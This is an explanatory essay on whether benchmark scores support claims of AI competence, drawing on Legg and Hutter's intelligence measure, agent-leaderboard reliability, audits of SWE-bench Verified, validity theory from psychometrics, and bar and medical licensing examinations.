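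The theorem rules out ranking systems by general competence if every kind of problem gets equal weight, so anyone who says that one system is more generally competent than another is assuming that some problems count for more, whether or not they say which. The theorem does not show that general intelligence is impossible, as some people have concluded, because almost all of the relations in the average are patternless, and nobody needs a system that can predict noise. Where wet days tend to follow wet days, for example, the program that repeats the last digit forecasts the weather better than its opposite.

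### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed an explicit weighting in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. An agent that notices the coins are biased will change its guesses and earn more. Legg and Hutter think seemingly any game, problem or test fits this format.

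Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

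Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally, because there are infinitely many and no probability distribution can spread evenly over an infinite list. They based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider preferring 10 part of intelligence, so they want their measure to reward such choices on average.

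Legg and Hutter's measure of general intelligence ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude agent that records which actions have paid off, and mostly repeats them, would score higher because it makes some progress in many environments. When critics raised the no-free-lunch theorem, Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply because they don't weight all environments equally. This is a good reply, but it means that their notion of general intelligence depends on the weights.

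*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects those weights and the appeal to Occam's razor behind them. The appeal does have a gap. Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe when several fit the evidence, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters more. A hospital ward would take a very long program to describe, as would most places where people want competent help, so the weights would give success there little importance.

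*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. But some concentration of this kind is unavoidable, because if the weights of infinitely many environments add up to a finite total, a finite number of environments must hold nearly all of it. The disagreement is therefore about which environments those should be. The first premise of the "whole wide world" argument is that a test is finite, but a finite test can still cover nearly everything that a given weighting counts.

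The most serious objection concerns the reference machine. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which here is set by the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter note that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, equal to the length of a program that translates between the two. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 100-bit translator could change some weights by a factor of up to about 10³⁰. They acknowledge that the choice of machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor when the machines are simple and the agents highly intelligent, but they don't prove it.

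Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the top as one likes. In their construction, one environment behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the favoured behaviour, and gives no reward from then on if it deviates. They then pick a machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets most of the weight and deviating is rarely worthwhile. The theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same machine, but on a suitably rigged machine it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1.

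Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. But there is no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translator to some standard computer, but then someone has to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by giving more weight to machines that others can simulate with short programs, but no stable set of weights exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". This is a fair description of the mathematics, though their proofs don't show that reasonable choices of machine lead to conflicting ratings of agents of practical interest.

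Nobody could use the measure as a test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. It matters here as the most ambitious attempt to define general competence without reference to human interests. Legg and Hutter had to state a weighting, which other people can reject. Benchmark makers also use a weighting, but they often set it by how many questions of each kind they have. A developer who wants a weighting with a clearer basis can take it from records of what people need done, such as a database of occupations for paid work.

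### Failures too rare to show up in an average

For some uses, the worst cases matter more than the average. A model that advises on drug doses can have an excellent average score and still be unusable if one answer in 200 is dangerous. When a test finds no failures, the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), can't show how uncertain the failure rate is, because it is zero for any perfect score, even on a test of only ten questions.

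Statisticians use the rule of three when n random trials produce no failures. They can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, the limit is 1%. To see why, suppose the true failure rate were exactly 1%. The chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely, so either the rate is below 1% or the tester was unusually lucky.

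The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. A single failure among the 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a 1% limit allows for 10,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million daily requests. A tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 requests, and most benchmarks contain far fewer trials than that.

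This assumes that the trials are independent and come at random from the situations where people will use the system. Running one question 300 times only puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that question. The rule doesn't hold if testers leave out the situations where failures happen. Suppose a model always fails on requests in one regional dialect, which make up 2% of real use, and the testers all write standard English. They could run a million trials without seeing a failure. The rule also doesn't cover people who try to make the system fail, since they don't choose their requests at random.

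### When more tasks stop helping

A model's score depends on the harness around it as well as on the tasks. The harness matters most for agents, which are systems that work through many steps, for example to book a flight or repair a program. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) examined how much of the ranking on agent leaderboards would stay the same if the tasks or harness changed. Its main data are 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers at Princeton run. The data cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

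They divide the variation in results into parts with different causes, a method that psychologists developed under the name generalizability theory. For the ranking of models on one benchmark, their formula is, with simplified symbols,

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variation due to lasting differences between models. T is the variation due to some models being better at particular tasks, H is the variation due to some models working better with particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variation. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. A reliability of 1 means the ranking depends only on lasting differences between the models, while a reliability near 0 means it is mostly noise.

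As the number of tasks grows, the terms with T and E shrink towards zero, but H/h does not change. For example, if M and H were equal and the benchmark used two harnesses, reliability could not exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks.

Hardy and colleagues found that this limit matters in practice. The nine benchmarks rank complete systems (a model in a given harness) with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. For the models themselves, reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise it by at most 0.097. It is lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, where unlimited tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. A leaderboard that helps a company choose a complete product can therefore be a poor guide for a researcher comparing the underlying models.

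Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks helps more. A model that happens to suit one benchmark has an advantage on all of that benchmark's tasks, so adding more of them doesn't average the advantage out. With the same total number of tasks, the researchers project a reliability of about 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would still give a reliability of about 0.71 and would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs.

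They also tested their model ranking against four outside benchmarks. Its average agreement with them was 0.79, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven models.

The estimates for harnesses are less certain than those for tasks, because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses, and developers often build a harness for one benchmark. The estimated agreement between harnesses on Online-Mind2Web is 0.15, but the plausible range runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the leading models are nearly equal, they are hard to rank reliably even with a well-made benchmark. The ceiling of 0.097 therefore applies only to these leaderboards with these models, and a benchmark with very few tasks could gain more from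 adding some.

Pooling nine benchmarks doesn't remove selection bias either. If all nine favour tasks that a computer can score, a model that is especially good at such tasks will outscore other models on all of them. The ranking would then be highly reliable but could still be wrong about the work that all nine leave out. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can be reliable without being valid.

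## The steps from a test score to a claim of competence

Whether a test is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from its scores. A French vocabulary quiz may be good for sorting pupils into classes but a poor way to choose an interpreter. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity concerns how people interpret and use a score. Michael Kane, who also worked on educational testing, later refined this view and in 2013 described how to check such an interpretation.

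Kane treats the steps from a score to a conclusion as an argument that people can write down and examine. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt his method to benchmarks. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw and list the conditions under which it would follow from the score. They then look for evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They often have to repeat the process, because they tend to start with a conclusion that is too broad to check.

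### Five inferences and their conditions

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five inferences that people draw from benchmark scores. Each has its own conditions, which are sufficient but not always necessary.

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | A model's score on the test items | Its expected score on new items from the same source | The model is independent of the test items; the items are a random sample; there are enough of them |
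| Extrapolation | Its expected score on one benchmark | Its score on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data; scores under one metric are informative about scores under others |
| Conceptualization | Its scores across benchmarks | Its performance on the task itself | The test problems capture the task; the data represent its variety; the metric rewards doing the task well |
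| Predictability | The best score of any tested model | The best score that is possible | The models are varied and have enough data; they have all the relevant information |
| Decision | Performance on the task | A rule for acting on scores | The rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair to different groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

Computer vision researchers long treated scores on ImageNet as a measure of progress in image classification generally. Error rates in the annual ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Getting from those figures to a claim about image classification in general takes three steps, which are generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization.

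Generalization was in doubt because researchers had spent years adjusting their methods to the same test images. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by following the original procedure. Established models did about 11% to 14% worse on it but ranked in the same order. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models. If researchers had been adapting to the old images, the drop should not have shrunk, so Recht and colleagues attributed it to slight differences in how they had collected the new images.

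The evidence on extrapolation is similar. A model's rank on ImageNet predicts its rank on many other image datasets very well, but its score can fall sharply after small changes to the images.

Conceptualization is weaker. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, although about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. To compensate, the competition let a program make five guesses and marked it correct if one matched the official label. A program that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would be marked correct. A program that named two other kinds of schnauzer and several objects in the background would be marked wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore think ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere.

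The predictability of an outcome limits how well any model can score, so it matters most when scores are low. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that tried to predict facts about American 15-year-olds, such as their school grades, from surveys of their families going back to birth. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. These results support the claim that such outcomes are hard to predict from the data researchers usually have. They don't show that the outcomes are unpredictable, because the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables to sort through, and the surveys missed things that mattered. Later interviews found, for example, a child who did better at school than predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate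 family.

A decision based on a score needs further support even when everyone agrees on what the score means. A hospital might accept that a model reads scans accurately on average and still reject it, because it makes more mistakes with one group of patients or because junior doctors would stop learning to read scans themselves. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using "validity" for both the meaning and the use of a score, arguing that they need different kinds of support and different methods. Kane kept them within one framework. But both agree that evidence about what a score means does not by itself justify a way of using it.

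### Why a wider claim needs more evidence

Kane compared an argument from a score to a bridge with several spans, each of them an inference. A broad claim needs more inferences, and the whole argument can fail if one of them does. If each inference has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the argument has a 90% chance of holding for a claim that needs only generalization, 73% for one that also needs extrapolation and conceptualization, and 59% for one that needs all five inferences. Real inferences are seldom independent, but an argument is never more likely to hold than its weakest inference. If an inference fails, the conclusion could still be true, but the score would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

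The evidence also has to come from outside the benchmark, because adding more similar items can't show whether a result carries over to other benchmarks or whether the items represent the task. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 35.2% of papers compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. So most benchmark makers leave these checks to the people who use the scores.

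### From SWE-bench Verified to software engineering

Researchers have checked several of these steps for SWE-bench Verified, for some years one of the main tests of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that programmers have since resolved. The system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check whether the change works without breaking anything else.

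OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and remove the unfair ones, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. Someone might conclude from such a score that the system can do software engineering.

**Generalization.** The projects and their original fixes are public, so a model may have trained on the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue never mentioned,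 and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it.

OpenAI's evidence shows that models had seen some of the answers, which breaks the condition that the model is independent of the test items. OpenAI concludes that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming, but this goes further than its evidence, which doesn't establish how many points seeing the answers added.

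The best score had risen by only six points in six months. To find out whether current models were reaching their limit, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue didn't mention, so a program that fixed the problem under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one original fix had dealt with three issues, but the system was told about only one of them.

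Many of the failures therefore came from the benchmark, which didn't give the models information they needed. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so it amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If an honest solver could do none of these, it could score at most about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit. A model might pass a few flawed tests by luck, but a score far above 84% would be a reason to suspect that it had seen the answers.

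**Conceptualization.** Tests that reject correct solutions make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI audited only tasks on which a model had struggled, so it had little chance of finding tests that accept bad solutions. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines such tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects and decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them which changes came from people.

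The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions vary. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR says that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor code quality or broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem at all.

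So passing the tests is a poor measure of whether code meets its maintainers' standard. The result doesn't show that the models couldn't meet that standard. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work, and METR expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Some evidence suggests that acceptance has been rising more slowly than test scores, but it largely disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

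The two investigations' findings on flawed tests look different but may be compatible. The maintainers in METR's study also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI found flawed tests in most of the tasks it audited, but it chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where flaws are most likely, and a flawed test can still reject a change that is wrong. METR's sample is also too small to rule out a rate several times higher.

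The benchmark covers only part of software engineering. In METR's sample, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. Software engineers also decide what to build, design large systems and keep them running for years, but the benchmark doesn't test this work.

**Extrapolation.** OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models at first solved only 23.3% of its 731 public tasks, far below their scores on SWE-bench Verified, so a score on one did not carry over to the other. Within eight months the figure had reached 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions, while others have tests that an incomplete fix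 can pass.

A system that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. The 80.3% must therefore include at least 10 points from broken tasks. But these tasks can't explain most of the improvement. Even if the best system passed all of them, it still solved sound tasks worth about 50 points, more than double the entire score eight months earlier. Models had improved a great deal, but it remains uncertain how much of that improvement was in programming.

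**Decision.** In early 2025, when leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. A manager who bought AI tools because of their scores might have lost time. That finding is now old, and current tools may well save time. But the score still leaves out things a manager needs to know, such as how long it takes to check the system's work and how much harm a bad change does once customers are using it. It also can't predict wider effects, such as METR's suggestion that maintainers' standards may shift as AI systems write and review more of the code.

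A high score on SWE-bench Verified still supports the modest claim that the system can often make small changes to well-known Python projects that pass the projects' tests. Scores also give some indication of which models are better, but maintainers could rank the models differently, because GPT-5 had noticeably more problems with code quality than Anthropic's models.

### How optimising for a test weakens it

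Memorising answers is an extreme case of a more general problem. A score partly reflects the ability people care about and partly a skill that is useful only on the test, such as guessing which function names its authors expect. In the simplest model,

score = ability + test-specific skill

Suppose the two parts vary independently from one AI system to another. If a system scores above average, the best estimate of how far its ability exceeds the average is

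(score − average score) × var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(test-specific skill))

where var is the variance, a measure of how much systems differ. The fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting ability from the score, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of the score. Because the two parts are independent, the covariance is just var(ability), and the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. The estimate is exact if both parts follow a normal distribution, and otherwise it is the best that a straight line can do.

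For example, let ability have a standard deviation of 8 points and test-specific skill one of 6. Ability then accounts for 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64, of the variance in scores, so a system that scores 20 points above average probably has about 13 points more ability than average. Now suppose only some developers start training for the test, and the standard deviation of test-specific skill doubles to 12. Ability's share of the variance drops to 64/(64 + 144), or 0.31, and the same 20-point lead indicates only about 6 points of ability. A high scorer is still probably more able than a low scorer, but the score is a weaker proxy for ability.

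That calculation applies to choosing among existing systems. When a developer changes a system to raise its score, its ability may not improve at all. If the training adds 15 points of test-specific skill and nothing else, the score rises by 15 and ability stays the same. A customer who applied the old fraction of 0.64 would credit the system with nearly 10 points of ability it did not gain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them as targets.

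A benchmark score can overstate a system's true success rate even if nobody cheats. A developer might try 20 versions of a system on a 500-task benchmark and announce the best result. If all 20 have a true success rate of 80% and chance affects their scores independently, the best score will exceed that rate by about 3 percentage points on average. Versions of the same system tend to fail on the same tasks, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it still favours the developer.

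On the other hand, people who practise for a test often learn something useful, so their ability rises along with their score. Something similar seems to have happened with ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a study by Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt, who took six learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet, trained them on a different collection of pictures called ImageNot, and found similar gains. Years of competition over one set of pictures had produced methods that also worked on another. Researchers could retrain those methods on any pictures, whereas a memorised bug fix only helps with one bug.

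One way to tell the two apart is to test the old and new versions of a system on tasks that its developer has not seen. If a 15-point gain on the benchmark shrinks to 2 points on those tasks, most of the gain was specific to the benchmark.

### What would a reasoning benchmark have to measure?

Reasoning ability is a construct, so nobody can inspect it directly the way a maintainer can look at a piece of code and judge whether it is good. A test of reasoning ability can only be checked against other tests. Kane accepted that his method needs a supporting theory in such cases, and psychologists disagree about what kind of theory would be adequate.

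Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the oldest answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The questionnaire might equally measure academic ambition or a tendency to anxiety. Suppose the scores also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends (0.45) and how badly they think after painful electric shocks (0.55), but almost not at all with their career aims. Of the two, only anxiety would explain the whole pattern.

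Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relationships a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network, and a test measures the construct if its scores show the relationships the network predicts. They thought a later measure could replace the first one as the standard. For example, people first judged temperature by touch, found that a column of mercury agreed fairly well with what they felt, and eventually trusted the thermometer more because it made other regularities clearer.

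Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this is the best approach for language models. Researchers who want a reasoning benchmark would start with a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities, which he suggests borrowing from human psychology. They would then build a separate test for each kind of reasoning task, such as continuing a number sequence or drawing a conclusion from two premises, and check that it agrees with other tests of the same task. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the scores on these tests. The researchers would then compare scores across many models to check that reasoning correlates with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and not with emotional intelligence.

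This would take much more work than writing a set of puzzles and calling it a reasoning benchmark. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even psychologists seldom follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben thinks the work should be easier with language models, which can take any number of tests without getting tired or dropping out of the study.

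But the same correlations may be harder to interpret, because larger models trained on more data may do better at nearly everything. Reasoning and emotional intelligence would then rise together across models even if they are separate abilities. The expected pattern also comes from humans. Freiesleben acknowledges that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a language model, but he wants to start from the human pattern because people who hear that a model can reason will assume it has the abilities that go with reasoning in a person.

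Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the idea that a pattern of correlations can make a test valid. On their view, a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition is simple, and it includes the causal link that a network of correlations leaves out. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Shoe size still doesn't measure reading ability, because differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size.

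To validate a reasoning benchmark on this account, researchers would have to find the mechanism that does the reasoning inside a model and show that it produces the scores. They might weaken that mechanism and check that the model then does worse on the benchmark but can still recall facts. They can attempt this with language models because they can inspect and alter every number in the system. So far, according to Freiesleben, they have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. He also doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning ability, beyond behaving as if it did. These problems make the causal account very hard to apply today, but a definition of validity can be correct even if nobody yet knows how to meet it.

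Kane's approach requires less theory when the claim is modest. Someone who only wants to know whether a model will solve new logic puzzles of a certain kind can check the conditions for generalization without defining reasoning. Freiesleben objects that the approach is little help with claims about reasoning itself, because it doesn't give researchers a definition of the word. Kane thought such claims usually need a nomological network, so the two approaches are compatible. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise include a theory of the construct among the conditions for claims about language models' capabilities.

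The accounts differ most when the results are odd. Some studies suggest that language models do very well at reasoning and badly at working memory. Researchers who rely on a nomological network would have to decide whether the reasoning tests or the memory tests are faulty, or whether reasoning works differently in these systems, and they can't settle this from the correlations alone. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. Followers of Borsboom and colleagues would want to know what inside the model produced each score. The mismatch may not matter to a company that wants a model to check short contracts, but a company that plans to give the model a 400-page agreement should test whether it can still use information from page 3 when it reaches the end.

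## What licensing and academic examinations show about people

The complaint that a short test can't represent a wide domain applies equally to examinations for people. The Uniform Bar Examination, a two-day test that most American states have used in recent years to admit lawyers, has 200 multiple-choice questions, six half-hour essays and two 90-minute tasks in which candidates work from a file of documents. Candidates don't have to argue before a judge or calm an angry client. Professions have dealt with this problem partly by choosing questions through a documented procedure and partly by limiting what a pass is supposed to mean.

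### From a survey of practice to a pass mark

The procedure starts with a practice analysis, a study of what people in the profession actually do. Kane's *The Role of Licensure Tests* describes how this works for law. Examiners survey new lawyers about the problems they handle, and experts rule out work that is too advanced or specialised for a beginner. The examiners then identify the knowledge and skills the remaining problems require. The survey also helps them decide how much weight to give each area of practice.

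Licensing examinations deliberately differ from an ordinary working week. Examiners consider how harmful it would be to miss a problem, as well as how common the problem is. Kane quotes a 1979 recommendation to test more heavily on problems that are "uncommon but harmful if missed". For example, a family doctor sees far more colds than cases of meningitis, but missing meningitis can kill the patient. Examiners also leave out routine work such as scheduling and record keeping.

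The examiners record the result in a blueprint, a table that sets how many questions each subject and skill will get. Question writers write questions to match it, and the examiners try out new questions by mixing them, unscored, into a live examination. In the multiple-choice part of the bar examination, 25 of the 200 questions don't count. If candidates who do well on the rest of the test tend to get a new question wrong, it is probably ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. This check catches bad questions, but it can't reveal a skill that the whole examination leaves out, because it only compares each question with the rest of the examination.

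The examiners also need a pass mark. Many use the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every judge estimates the chance that this person would answer correctly. A judge's estimates add up to the score that he or she expects from the borderline candidate, and the average over all judges becomes the pass mark. Here is an invented example with four questions:

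| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Question 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Question 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Question 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Expected score | 2.70 | 2.30 | 2.65 |

The average is 2.55 out of 4, so the pass mark is about 64%. Judge B alone would have set it at 58% and Judge A at 68%. Panels often discuss their differences and look at how real candidates did before they give final estimates. This usually brings the estimates closer together, but the judges can still agree on a mark that is too high or too low. Kane accepts that any passing score rests on a judgement about how good is good enough. In 2024, states that used the Uniform Bar Examination set passing scores between 260 and 270 out of 400, so a candidate with 265 could practise in some states but not others.

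The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional bodies, sets rules for credentialing tests. These include tests for licences, which the law requires, and for certificates, which are usually voluntary. Raymond points out that the distinction is not always clear, because some states require radiologic technologists to pass a "voluntary" certification test. Under the Standards, a testing programme has to define the content its test covers and give evidence that competent work in the occupation requires that content. It should also report how consistent its pass and fail decisions are. The programme should base the pass mark on what the work requires and not move it to control how many people pass.

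The Standards rely mainly on expert judgement that a credentialing test has the right content. They give less weight to evidence that people with higher scores do better work later, because these tests aren't meant to predict performance in a particular job.

### Kane's argument that a licence is not a prediction

Kane explained the reasoning behind this position in a 1982 article, *The Validity of Licensure Examinations*, and restated it in a later account of bar examinations. He first considers the alternative of watching candidates at work, which can be feasible for someone who operates one kind of machine. Legal work is far more varied, a case can take months, and an incompetent candidate could harm a real client. Assessors also notice the candidate's age, race and accent, which may influence their marks.

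Examiners could instead treat the score as a prediction of how good a lawyer the candidate will become. To check this, they would need a sound measure of how well lawyers serve their clients, and income and awards are poor substitutes. They would also need to know how candidates who failed would have done as lawyers, but those candidates never get to practise.

Kane argues that examiners should claim only that a licensing examination measures certain abilities that safe practice requires. In his example, a lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it doesn't make someone a good negotiator. A low score is a good reason to keep someone out, but people who score high won't necessarily excel at the work. The pass mark also shouldn't be too high, because knowing more than the work requires may not make someone a better lawyer.

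This makes the claim much easier to support, but it still involves some prediction. The claim that people below the pass mark would endanger clients is a prediction about what they would do if the state admitted them. The practice analysis supports this prediction indirectly, by showing that new lawyers use contract law. It is much better evidence for including contract law in the examination than for setting the pass mark at 266.

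The licensing decision also rests on more than the examination. Candidates normally need a degree, and Kane regards the two requirements as complementary. Law schools can set projects that take months but differ in how strictly they mark, whereas an examination lasts only hours but everyone faces the same questions. Character checks are meant to catch serious warning signs, such as a felony or a lie about something important, not to find exceptionally virtuous candidates. Doctors also spend years in supervised training, and regulators can later discipline or remove doctors and lawyers who turn out to be unsafe.

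### Why doctors sit many short cases

Examiners once hoped to judge a medical student by watching the student carefully examine one patient. Kane recounts that the US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to make such assessments reliable. When it then compared pairs of ratings from different observers who had watched the same student with different patients, the ratings agreed no better than chance.

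Some of the disagreement came from the observers, but much of it came from the students. People's performance varies a lot from task to task, even when well-trained teams do the marking. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka found the same variation among experienced physicians in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). They looked for a general skill of diagnosis by having physicians work through simulated cases, but success on one case poorly predicted success on the next. Diagnosis seems to depend heavily on what a doctor knows about the condition. Examiners call this case specificity, and Swanson, Norman and Linn made it one of the main lessons of their 1995 review of performance tests in the health professions.

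If scores on any two cases have a correlation of r, the reliability of a test with k cases is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The reliability of a test with k cases is the expected correlation between scores on that test and scores on another set of k similar cases. If one case has a reliability of 0.20, four cases reach 0.50 and twenty reach 0.83. Examiners therefore replaced a few long cases with many short ones. In the clinical examination that Canada introduced in 1993, each candidate went through 20 cases, spending 5 or 10 minutes on each with a person trained to play a patient. A physician watched and filled in a checklist.

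In a ten-minute short case, candidates cannot show how they would look after a patient with diabetes for ten years. The long cases were more realistic, but a candidate's result depended largely on which patient they got.

### Doctors' scores and what happened to their patients

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) covers 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian examination between 1993 and 1996 and were licensed in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, medical regulators had investigated and upheld 696 patient complaints about these doctors. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had a 38% higher rate of upheld complaints, with a plausible range of 18% to 61%. That is about 1.2 extra complaints a year for every 100 doctors, compared with an average of about 3.

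The association is more impressive because the communication score was a rough measure, based on only three or four of the 20 cases and with a reliability between 0.25 and 0.50. Random error in a score weakens its relationship with anything else, so a better measure of communication would probably have predicted complaints more strongly. The score also improved on predictions made from the written examination alone. Still, 83% of the doctors had no upheld complaint, so a low score is a poor basis for predicting whether a particular doctor will have one.

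*Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians’ Future Performance* (2024), a smaller study of 539 family doctors in Alberta, had a different result. Doctors with lower written examination scores were more likely to have an upheld complaint, but clinical examination scores were not clearly related to complaints. Neither finding is strong, because only 38 doctors had an upheld complaint and the researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

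Complaints also depend on how willing patients are to complain, so other researchers have looked at deaths. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) studied doctors who had trained abroad and were working in the United States. Among their patients with heart attacks or heart failure, the risk of dying in hospital was about 4% lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's score on the clinical knowledge part of the US Medical Licensing Examination.

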